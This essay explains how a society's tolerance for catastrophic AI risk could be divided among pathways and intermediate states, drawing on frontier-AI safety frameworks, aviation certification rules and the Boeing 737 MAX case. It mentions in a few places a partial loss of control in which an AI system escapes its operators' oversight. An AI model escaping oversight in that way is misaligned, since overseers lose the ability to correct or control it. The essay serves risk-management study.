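# Dividing an overall tolerance for catastrophic AI risk among pathways and intermediate states

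## What it means to divide a risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most overall risk a society will accept from an activity, stated as a probability and a severity of harm over a period of time. In a few industries where one accident can kill hundreds of people, regulators set such limits and engineers divide them among the ways a system could fail, each of which has to stay within its share. Aircraft certification works roughly like this. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have proposed something similar for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Society would first decide how much catastrophic risk from AI it will accept. Someone would then divide that amount among the routes by which AI could cause a catastrophe, and use each share to work out how capable a model may become before it needs stronger safeguards and how strong those safeguards have to be.

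### The terms, with one example

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and the severity of harm. A tolerance needs both, so a limit of "one per cent a year" is incomplete unless it states which harm it covers. Definitions of an AI catastrophe differ enormously. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over a billion dollars in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). One per cent a year would be a fairly strict limit under SB 53's definition but a very lax one under Chin's.

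In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) would prefer to state the tolerance entirely in numbers, as probability times severity per unit of time. For now, they accept a tolerance that describes a scenario in words and gives a number only for its probability, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

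Suppose an AI model is capable enough in biology to help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. A malicious group gets access to the model, the safeguards fail, the group makes the pathogen and releases it, and a great many people die. This chain of events, from the AI system to the catastrophe, is a pathway. The part of the risk tolerance allotted to it is its pathway budget.

At some point in the chain, the group has the pathogen but has not yet released it. This is an intermediate state, a condition that comes before the catastrophe and may or may not lead to it. The police may find the group first, or the release may fail. The chance that mass death follows once the group has the pathogen is the conditional probability of catastrophe. Some intermediate states lie on several pathways. Thieves with a copy of a powerful model could use it for a biological attack or an attack on a power grid.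 A partial loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its operators' oversight for a while without yet doing mass harm, could also lead to more than one outcome.

People can measure indicators long before any of this happens, and Campos and colleagues use two kinds. A key risk indicator (KRI) is a proxy for risk, such as the model's score on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. A key control indicator (KCI) is a measure of how well a safeguard works, such as the share of harmful requests that get past the model's filters.

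### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues distinguish two easily confused kinds of limit. A risk threshold is a limit on estimated risk itself. In their example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which further safeguards become necessary. In these terms, a risk tolerance is a risk threshold that covers all catastrophic pathways together, and a pathway budget is a risk threshold for a single pathway. Usage in the field is looser. Koessler and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 2023 framework applied "risk thresholds" to limits on what models can do.

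Developers mostly use capability thresholds because they can test capabilities. A company can find out whether its model answers hard virology questions. To estimate the risk, it would also have to know how many people want to carry out a biological attack, how competent they are, and how well society would cope. Past incidents provide little data on any of this. The knowledge is also split between companies, which understand their models, and governments, which hold the intelligence on malicious actors.

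In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) read twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risk and found none that expressed a tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. OpenAI came fairly close. It defined severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic costs, but didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept. In September 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or capability-based, with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" that nobody has quantified.

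A capability threshold does not account for the likelihood of harm. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, observe that such thresholds mainly capture whether harm is possible and often leave out the threat landscape around the model. A threshold may be needlessly strict if hardly anyone is able and willing to misuse the capability. It may also be too lenient, because if the number of capable attackers doubles, the risk rises while the model's test score stays the same.

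A total risk tolerance also cannot be divided among capability thresholds, because test scores in different subjects have no common unit. A company that sets one capability threshold for cyberattacks and another for biology cannot tell whether the two correspond to the same level of risk. Risk thresholds can share a unit, such as expected deaths per year, so they can add up to a total. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, though for now as one consideration among several.

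### Two rules of arithmetic

The first rule concerns the total. Write $C_1, C_2, \dots, C_n$ for the events that pathway 1, pathway 2 and so on end in catastrophe within the period. Then

$$P(C_1 \text{ or } C_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } C_n) \le P(C_1) + P(C_2) + \dots + P(C_n).$$

If three pathways have yearly chances of catastrophe of 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%, the chance that at least one of them leads to catastrophe is at most 1.0% a year.

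This sum rule holds whether or not the pathways are independent. The sum can overstate the total risk but not understate it, because it counts a future once for each pathway that ends in catastrophe. If the three pathways are independent, the true figure is 0.997%, so the sum is almost exact. If the two smaller catastrophes happen only in years when the largest one also happens, the true figure is 0.5%. The true figure can never be lower than the largest single term, so with $n$ pathways the sum is at most $n$ times the true figure.

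If the pathway budgets add up to no more than the tolerance, and every pathway stays within its budget, then the combined risk of those pathways stays within the tolerance, however the pathways are correlated. American rules for rocket launches illustrate this. Regulators used to apply a separate limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure). Koessler and colleagues report that in 2016 regulators replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million, close to the 90 in a million that the separate limits added up to. When a tolerance is divided among narrower categories, each category needs a smaller limit.

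A total risk tolerance can be divided into different kinds of parts, as long as they add up to the total. *CENTRY* (2026), a method for tracking an AI system's risk continuously, divides its total budget into one budget each for datasets, hardware and models. This suits an engineer who wants to know which component to fix. It suits catastrophes less well, because a single chain of events usually involves the data, the hardware and the model together, and someone has to decide which component's budget the risk counts against. Dividing by pathway avoids that decision by counting the risk of the whole chain against one budget.

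The second rule, the chain rule, concerns a single pathway:

$$\text{frequency of catastrophe} = \text{frequency of the intermediate state} \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{intermediate state}).$$

Suppose an intermediate state arises once every 50 years on average and leads to catastrophe one time in ten. The pathway's risk is then 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year, or an average of one catastrophe every 500 years.

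(Strictly, 0.002 is the expected number of catastrophes per year and not a probability. The expected number is never smaller than the probability of at least one, so putting it into the sum rule errs on the safe side.)

Engineers have multiplied probabilities along chains of events like this for half a century. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. Fault trees trace an unwanted outcome back to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and event trees follow an initial failure forward through its possible consequences. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI, calculating risk as the product of how often something sets off a chain of events, the probability that the whole chain then occurs, and the size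 of the resulting harm.

The chain rule does not assume independence either, as long as the second factor is conditional on the first. People go wrong when they multiply unconditional probabilities instead. Suppose an attack has two steps that each succeed 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 1% of the time, but if one underlying skill decides both, the figure could be close to 10%. Jackson and colleagues note that most current AI risk models assume independent parameters and that this is rarely justified, since an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Replacing the assumption takes a lot of work, because a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten parameters has forty-five.

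### Working down and working up

These rules can serve two opposite procedures. One, working down, starts from the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues describe it in three steps: define the acceptable risk, model the pathways from AI capabilities to harm, and use that model to find the capabilities at which the risk would become unacceptable. Campos and colleagues add the division by treating the tolerance as a "budget" that a developer divides among different capabilities, each with its own scenarios of harm. They also account for safeguards. Once the tolerance and a KRI threshold are fixed, the risk model gives the minimum KCI threshold, and more generally any two of the three determine the third. A pathway budget alone therefore does not determine a capability limit, because a more capable model with better safeguards may fit within the same budget as a less capable model with worse ones.

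Working up starts from what models can do and ends with an estimate. Murray and colleagues have developed this approach furthest for cyberattacks. They choose representative scenarios and break each into quantities such as the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per successful attack. They first estimate these quantities assuming little or no AI assistance. Experts then judge how much a model with a given benchmark score would change them, and a simulation combines the judgements, with their uncertainty, into a distribution of yearly damage. The result might support a claim such as "if a model scores above this level, we are 90% confident that expected damage exceeds a billion dollars a year". The estimate does not determine whether a billion dollars a year is too much.

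Both procedures need a quantified model of how capabilities turn into harm, but they place different demands on it. An upward estimate that covers only some scenarios is a lower bound on the total risk. Jackson and colleagues, summarising a workshop of 22 experts, say that many current methods may produce only lower bounds. A lower bound is still useful for finding the weak step in an attack or comparing two safeguards, but it is much less useful for showing that risk lies below a limit, which requires an upper bound.

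### What the downward route assumes

Turning a risk tolerance into limits on real models requires five things. Two of them, the total tolerance and the rule for dividing it, are decisions that people could in principle make now, while the other three depend on knowledge.

1. *An agreed total.* Campos and colleagues think that regulators should set it through a democratically legitimate process, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft. Until someone does, each company settles the matter implicitly through the safeguards it happens to choose. Stelling and colleagues found no company that documents how it would arrive at a tolerance.

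2. *A list of pathways.* The sum rule bounds the risk of the pathways in the sum and of no others. Complete lists are very hard to make for a general-purpose technology, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly advises starting with a limited number of scenarios. That is a reasonable way to begin, but budgets that use up the whole tolerance on a partial list leave nothing for whatever is missing.

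3. *A rule for sharing.* Any set of budgets with the right sum satisfies the arithmetic, including absurd ones. Campos and colleagues suggest that experts guide the split by the benefits expected from each capability and the developer's strategic priorities. In practice developers judge risks one at a time, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes criteria for accepting the combination as often absent or implicit. It is unclear, for instance, whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole system unacceptable, or whether an equal reduction somewhere else could make up for it, as some established risk standards allow.

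4. *A known link from indicator to harm.* A pathway budget is a probability and a KRI is a test score, so someone has to know what a given score does to the probability. For loss of control, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds it still difficult to say at what thresholds models would be likely enough to undermine human control to warrant mandatory safeguards. It adds that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, which would make it hard to tell when a model had crossed even an agreed threshold. Campos and colleagues concede that present methods cannot rigorously show that meeting a KCI threshold keeps risk within the tolerance.

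5. *Estimates good enough to check compliance.* Suppose that a pathway's budget is 1 in 10,000 a year and the honest estimate of its risk is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Nobody can then say whether the pathway is within budget. An actuary can test a model of flood risk against flood records, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, so there is no record to test against. The companies that produce the estimates also have a reason to want low ones, and the wider the honest range, the easier it is to pick a figure from the bottom of it.

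## How aviation divides its accident budget

For large airliners, regulators limit each catastrophic failure condition to about one occurrence in a billion flight hours. A failure condition is a state of the aircraft caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, and regulators classify it by how severe its effects are. The one-in-a-billion limit is one share of a larger budget that British regulators worked out for Concorde.

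### From one in a million to one in a billion

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the British figures in 1982 and still uses them. A historical appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for manufacturers, gives the derivation, and the matching European text, EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, gives the same one. (EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.) It has four steps:

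1. Airliners of the time had about one serious accident per million flight hours, or $10^{-6}$ per hour.
2. Roughly 10% of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems, such as its controls and electrics. That makes $10^{-6} \times 0.1 = 10^{-7}$ per hour.
3. New designs should do no worse. One in ten million flight hours therefore became the target for all catastrophic system failures together.
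4. Suppose an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, and give each an equal share. The limit for one condition is $10^{-7} / 100 = 10^{-9}$ per hour, or one in a billion.

Only the accident rate in the first step comes directly from the historical record. The 10% was a rough estimate. EASA describes the 100 as "assumed, arbitrarily", and it was not based on a count of catastrophic failure conditions in Concorde or any other aircraft.

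The regulators assumed it because engineers cannot tell whether an aircraft meets the total of one in ten million until they have analysed all its systems together, a task the British authority found onerous and somewhat impractical. With a fixed share, the engineers who design the flight controls can check their own work without waiting for results from the fuel system's designers.

However, an aircraft can meet every share and still exceed the total. By the sum rule, 100 catastrophic conditions at the one-in-a-billion limit add up to at most $10^{-7}$ per hour, but 300 could add up to three times that. The FAA also allows a calculated probability to exceed the limit by a factor of three, because data on component failures are rarely precise. Other factors may well offset these excesses, since an aircraft may have fewer than 100 catastrophic conditions, and many of them may be far below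 the limit.

The FAA defends the old values on the grounds that aircraft designed using them, along with other safety rules, have proved acceptably safe in service. That defence is reasonable for a technology with a long operating record, but someone who picked a round number of AI pathways today could not use it.

### More severe conditions have to be rarer

The same guidance sets limits for less severe failure conditions. The limits are average probabilities per flight hour, each given as an order of magnitude.

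| Class | Typical effects | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | $10^{-3}$ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | $10^{-7}$ |
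| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ |

Each step down in severity allows a condition to be a hundred times more frequent. Two deaths count as "multiple", so the catastrophic class covers everything from an accident that kills two people to the loss of a full airliner.

An engineer therefore has to classify a condition's severity before knowing which limit applies. The severity also determines how much analysis the condition needs. For a major condition, engineering judgement and experience with similar systems may be enough. A hazardous or catastrophic condition usually needs a detailed safety analysis, with calculated probabilities as well as judgement.

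### One in a billion is not the accident rate

AI papers often quote one in a billion as aviation's tolerance for catastrophic accidents. Campos and colleagues, for example, write that the FAA sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents at less than one per billion flight hours. They convert this to one event per 114,155 plane years, the time one aircraft flying continuously would take to log a billion hours.

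The figure is correct, but it applies to a single failure condition. The FAA introduced its probability terms in *System Design Analysis* (1982) and noted that they relate to "an identified failure condition". In 2024 it added that its numerical values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

The total budget for all catastrophic system failures is one per ten million flight hours, or one per 1,142 plane years or so. The misreading therefore makes this budget look a hundred times stricter than it is. The misread figure is a thousand times lower than the historical rate of serious accidents that the derivation started from, which was one per million hours, or one per 114 plane years or so.

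Airliners crash more often than once in a billion flight hours. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, published *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* in 2019. In the covering letter, the panel's chair gave a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights. Even if every flight lasted ten hours, that would be at best one crash per 30 million hours, over thirty times the rate of one in a billion.

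The mistake does little harm to the framework of Campos and colleagues, who use aviation mainly to show that a regulator can set a tolerance, but it would matter a good deal to anyone who copied the number. A regulator who took one in a billion as the total for AI and divided it among 100 pathways would be dividing a figure that aviation had already divided, and would allow each pathway only one in 100 billion.

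### What the numbers do not cover

A design whose calculated failure probability meets the one-in-a-billion limit can still fail certification. The FAA considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a condition is "extremely improbable", because the analysis is uncertain. A low calculated probability is also not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. Certification also depends heavily on several other rules.

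**No single failure may be catastrophic**, however unlikely it seems. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the version of the guidance that Boeing followed for the 737 MAX, required designers to assume that single failures happen and ensure that the aircraft could still fly and land safely. Exceptions are very narrow. An older European version, the Joint Aviation Authorities' *System Design and Analysis*, states that a record of service without a particular failure "may be extensive, but it can never be enough". The rule protects people from bad estimates. If an aircraft can lose a part and keep flying, it is still safe from that part's failure even when an engineer has misjudged the failure rate by a factor of a thousand.

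Most catastrophic conditions therefore require at least two failures, and the calculation usually multiplies their probabilities as if they were independent. Suppose two redundant channels each fail with a probability of $10^{-5}$ in an hour. If they are independent, both fail with a probability of $10^{-10}$, a tenth of the limit. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both channels, the probability of losing both is about $10^{-8}$, ten times the limit.

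Manufacturers have to look for such common causes separately, and the FAA divides the search into three studies. The first covers equipment in the same zone of the aircraft. The second covers outside events, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre, that could damage several systems at once. The third covers shared errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. These studies may also reveal unforeseen failures.

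Hidden failures have their own limits. A backup system may break without anyone noticing, and the aircraft may then fly for months one failure away from disaster. Designers must eliminate such failures where practical. Otherwise, they must limit how long a failure can stay hidden, normally so that the chance of it being present is at most 1 in 1,000. If a catastrophe needs only two failures and one of them can stay hidden for more than one flight, the other must also have a probability of no more than about $10^{-5}$ per flight hour.

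One of the FAA's worked examples shows why the extra limits matter. A component fails 4 times per million hours and goes 1,000 hours between checks, so the chance that it is broken can reach 0.4%. The other failure needed for a catastrophe has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million per flight. The product is one in a billion, which meets the limit for a catastrophe. The design is still unacceptable, because the hidden failure has its own limit of 1 in 1,000, and 0.4% exceeds it. The hidden failure is an intermediate state on the pathway to catastrophe, and regulators limit the probability of both.

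Aviation regulators don't assign software a failure probability, because the JAA considered it infeasible to assess how many errors, or what kinds, remain in a finished program. They rely instead on development assurance, a disciplined process for specifying, building and checking a system to find errors before it enters service. The worse the effects of a malfunction would be, the more rigorous the process has to be. Complex systems have too many possible states to test exhaustively. The lack of a failure probability for software is an awkward precedent for AI, because software is the part of an aircraft that most resembles an AI model.

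Mistakes by crews and mechanics also have no assigned probability, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate one. If a crew can recognise a failure and respond without being overloaded, the analysis may treat the response as successful, in effect giving a correct response a probability of one.

Some equipment, such as evacuation slides and emergency lighting, is exempt from the probability requirements. Evacuations vary so much that the FAA could not define scenarios for calculating a probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Certain brake failures are exempt for a similar reason, but under a separate rule, a single failure may at most double the distance the aircraft needs to stop.

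EASA also excludes sabotage from the external events that the analysis covers. Many AI pathways begin with someone trying to cause harm, and aviation's division of one in ten million includes no share for such acts.

### The 737 MAX

The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, a flight-control program. The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they tended to push the nose up in some conditions. To counter this, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down when a sensor reported a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. It relied on one sensor at a time.

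Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it should not, and classed this condition as "major" in normal flight, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). On the scale above, a major condition is allowed to be 10,000 times as frequent as a catastrophic one. The rule against catastrophic single failures also did not apply, because Boeing had not classed the result as catastrophic, so one faulty sensor could activate MCAS.

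The classification depended on Boeing's assumptions that pilots would quickly notice the stabiliser moving, counter it with the controls and, if it continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance. Boeing also tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but the tests produced the stabiliser movement directly, without simulating the sensor fault that could cause it. The test pilots therefore did not face the fault's other effects, which included a shaking control column and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

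The NTSB compared the assumptions with three flights on which a faulty sensor reading had triggered MCAS. The crews responded differently on each flight, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. On the first of the two Lion Air flights, the crew switched off the electric stabiliser control and landed safely. The next day, a different crew in the same aircraft countered more than twenty automatic nose-down movements before losing control. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently used the cutoff switches, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the switches seem to have been back on shortly before the crash.

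In terms of the chain rule, the error was in the conditional probability of catastrophe given the intermediate state, an unwanted MCAS activation. Boeing assumed in its analysis that trained pilots would prevent a crash. Two of the three flights that investigators examined crashed, which is hard to reconcile with a failure that pilots could be relied on to handle. Three flights are still far too few to estimate the probability, especially since investigators examined them because of the crashes. FlightGlobal reported that, after the first crash, the FAA estimated the flaw could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it.

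Boeing had several chances to revisit the classification. In March 2016 it changed MCAS to work at lower speeds, reassessed the hazard in a simulator and kept the "major" rating. The JATR found no documented safety analysis for the later software versions, which included the low-speed function. Boeing had also analysed a worst case in which one angle-of-attack sensor failed completely while the other gave false readings. Because it had already rated that combination catastrophic, it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and so it missed how dangerous false readings from a single sensor had become on their own.

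Outside scrutiny was also weak. The FAA initially retained responsibility for reviewing MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to Boeing staff authorised to act on its behalf. The panel found signs of undue pressure on such staff and believed that more FAA involvement would probably have produced a safer design. It recommended that the FAA check whether each "major" hazard that depends on crew action could be catastrophic.

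I think the case counts against relying on the severity scale more than against dividing the budget.

A "catastrophic" classification would have ruled out the single-sensor design regardless of the sensor's failure rate, because no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic. The "major" classification removed that protection and required less of the analysis that might have exposed the mistake.

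The FAA (2020) required a repair that would allow safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, without depending on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, to activate only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and to stop before the stabiliser moves further than the pilots can counter with the control column. During the review, Boeing and the FAA also found an extremely remote failure of the flight control computers that required a timely response from the pilots. Boeing added a monitor to detect it and shut down the faulty commands automatically.

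## Choosing the overall tolerance for AI

Aviation regulators took their starting figure from the accident record. AI has no record of catastrophes, so whoever sets its tolerance has to choose the figure on other grounds. They also have to decide what the figure measures. A complete tolerance might read: "In any year, the chance that frontier AI from all developers together causes an event that kills more than a million people must be at most P." Almost every part of that sentence has to be chosen, including the time period, the developers covered and the number of deaths, and some of these choices matter as much as the value of P.

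### What the tolerance has to specify

The example counts only deaths, so a regulator who also worries about economic collapse needs a second limit, or a rule for converting economic losses into an equivalent number of deaths. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators commonly set two limits even for deaths alone. An individual limit caps the chance that any one person, such as someone who lives beside a power plant, will die. A societal limit caps the chance that a single event will kill many people, and is the kind mainly needed for catastrophic AI risk.

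The tolerance also needs a rule for which harms count as caused by AI. Lawyers ask whether a harm would have happened without the product, but that test is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which contributes a little to many things. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit could cover only first-order effects. Such a limit would include an attack by someone using the model but exclude hardship among workers displaced by AI. This makes the tolerance easier to apply, but it leaves out some of the harms that experts rate as most likely to become catastrophic.

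The area and period a limit covers are easier to settle. American nuclear regulators count individual risk within one mile of a plant and societal risk within 50 miles. AI companies serve customers all over the world, so an AI limit probably has to be global. Koessler and colleagues consider a period of 12 months, which fits the business cycle. However, a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, and a limit that covers only the year after each release would leave out the resulting catastrophe. The example avoids this by counting a catastrophe in the year it happens, whichever model contributed.

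The hardest choice is whether to count all the risk or only the risk that AI adds. Criminals attacked computer networks long before language models existed, so it would be odd to attribute all such attacks to AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer to count only the increase when AI worsens an existing danger. They prefer to measure that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. For a new danger, such as an AI system escaping human control, the total risk and the added risk are the same.

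Measuring an increase in risk requires a baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that developers variously use human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own previous model, or competitors' models. If the baseline moves, small increases can add up to a large one. For example, if each new model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk compared with the model before it, the risk could be a full percentage point higher after ten models, even though every model stayed within the limit. Comparing with competitors has a similar flaw, since each company can use the others' recklessness to justify its own. A fixed baseline, such as the risk before general-purpose AI, prevents both problems, although it becomes harder to estimate as time passes.

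The tolerance in the example also applies to "all developers together". *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford, points out that discussion tends to focus on individual companies' processes, while society accepts the risk from all of them at once. One company's tolerance is therefore a share of a total, and no one can judge whether that share is reasonable without knowing the total.

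### Three trade-offs behind the number

Koessler and colleagues identify three value judgements in setting P. One is how to weigh harms against benefits. People may reasonably accept more risk from an activity that does more good. Maritime regulators tried to make this precise by using company revenues to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks, then applying the same ratio to shipping. The method would work badly for AI, because much of the value of a scientific breakthrough may never appear as revenue. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* adds that cost-benefit analysis is generally poorly suited to decisions with high uncertainty and harms that nobody can price.

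A regulator must also judge how much the cost of safety should count. It could set a looser limit where safeguards are expensive, but many industries use two limits instead. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's annual risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Engineers call this "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Critics find the middle band vague, and some think it encourages too much caution. The advantage of using two limits for AI is that cost matters only below the upper one, so a company whose risk is above it cannot argue that a delay would be too expensive.

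The remaining judgement is which of two mistakes is worse. Society loses a technology that was safe enough if the limit is too strict or the risk estimate too high, and people die if the limit is too loose or the estimate too low. Koessler and colleagues think the margin of safety should grow with the size and irreversibility of the harm. The Dutch nuclear rule, for example, limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills $10 \times N$ people to $10^{-5}/N^2$. The limit is therefore 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people and 1 in 10 million for one that kills a hundred.

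Extending that formula to AI would be a mistake, because at a million deaths it gives a limit of one in a thousand trillion a year, which no analysis could verify. A regulator also has to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice, as it would if it lowered the limit to allow for uncertainty when analysts had already reported a pessimistic estimate.

### Who should set it

Koessler and colleagues prefer that regulators, rather than companies, set the tolerance, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. A company that gains from a release and bears little of the damage has little incentive to choose a strict limit. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and firms have to demonstrate that their products meet it. AI companies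 mainly govern themselves. According to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has asked governments to change this by setting an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence.

No regulator has set a tolerance yet, and Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, argue that developers should state one in the meantime. A written figure would let outsiders criticise a choice that companies now make implicitly. Campos and colleagues also want companies to consult the public and to justify any large departure from the norms of other industries. Writing the figure down early also helps because a company that has already finished a model has an incentive to find its risk acceptable.

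Companies that set their own tolerances could choose lax figures, which regulators might later treat as normal. But a company that publishes a lax tolerance would probably have had a lax unpublished one anyway, and critics can at least challenge a published figure. The more serious problem is that a stated limit gives the company a stronger motive to produce low risk estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require outside assessors, so even a limit that a company sets for itself works better with some public oversight.

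### Candidate figures

People have proposed or used very different limits. Koessler and colleagues collected the figures from other industries. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a wartime precedent. Russell's ceiling comes from press coverage, and the last row is an illustrative example from Campos and colleagues.

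| Origin | Harm | Highest acceptable chance |
|---|---|---|
| Individual limit in many industries | Death of a given person | 1 in a million a year |
| Societal limits in various industries | 1,000 deaths | From 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year |
| Arthur Compton, Manhattan Project | Ignition of the atmosphere | 3 in a million, for the project |
| Stuart Russell | Human extinction | From 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion, apparently per year |
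| SaferAI's example | A language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure | 1 in 10 a year |

The individual limit is the most widely shared, partly because regulators copied it from one another. It is surprisingly weak when applied to extinction. If AI had a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone each year, each person's risk of dying from it would be exactly at the limit, and the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year. Anyone who thinks this risk of extinction is worse than 8,000 scattered deaths a year has to choose a lower limit.

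Societal limits are designed for large accidents, but they differ by a factor of 100,000 across countries and industries. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, British authorities consider a yearly probability above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable in the transport of hazardous substances, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. A regulator who borrows a limit for AI therefore has to choose which one. Most definitions of an AI catastrophe also involve far more than 1,000 deaths.

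Compton was one of the scientists who worried that a nuclear bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. According to MIRI's essay, he decided he would leave the project if the probability was higher than three in a million, even at the risk of losing the race to the Nazis. His limit shows how much risk one serious person would accept when stopping was also dangerous. But it applied to a single project, and physicists understood the relevant laws well enough to calculate the danger, which nobody can do for advanced AI.

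In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell reasons that if one nuclear meltdown in ten million years is acceptable, an acceptable chance of extinction must be 10 to 100 times lower. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports the same argument with a meltdown risk of one in a million a year and an extinction ceiling of 1 in 100 million, comparable to the risk from an asteroid. The difference between the two versions matters little, because Russell's step from meltdown to extinction is a judgement rather than a calculation. Extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people as a meltdown, so a ceiling that kept expected deaths equal to those from meltdowns would be much lower.

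Experts can more easily estimate the likelihood of a scenario like the one from Campos and colleagues, which describes severity in words, and smaller attacks on infrastructure could provide some evidence in the meantime. The 10% is only an example of how a tolerance could be stated, not evidence that SaferAI would tolerate that much risk.

A tolerance expressed as scenarios is hard to divide. "Damage to critical infrastructure" could mean an hour without electricity or a month without it, and nobody can add a 10% chance of that to a one-in-a-million chance of mass death. Caputo and colleagues therefore would use numbers where the estimates are good enough, scenarios where they are not, and capability tests only where scenarios also fail.

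None of these figures was worked out for AI. The societal limits are probably the best starting point for catastrophes short of extinction, because regulators have had to apply them in practice, but they cannot determine how to weigh AI's benefits.

### What laws and companies have written down

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act specify how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic, but they set no acceptable probability for it, so neither contains a complete risk tolerance. Developers can use them to identify which harms to address, but not to decide when a model is safe enough.

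SB 53 leaves the choice of tolerance to each developer's own policy. Stelling and colleagues explain that it requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The wording of the frameworks matters because a company that has never stated a maximum probability of catastrophe cannot violate one.

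The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further into how companies decide. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk management framework that meets specified criteria. The Code's second draft, from December 2024, asked them to state the conditions under which they would stop developing or deploying a model because their safeguards could not keep its risk "below an unacceptable level" (quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). The third draft, from March 2025, called for risk tiers, which Caputo and colleagues define as categories of expected harm with a planned response for each. Stopping conditions and tiers both require a view of how much risk is too much, which the quoted draft wording does not provide.

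In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria, each from 0% to 100%. The median overall score was 18%. Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Almost all the rest scored below 10%.

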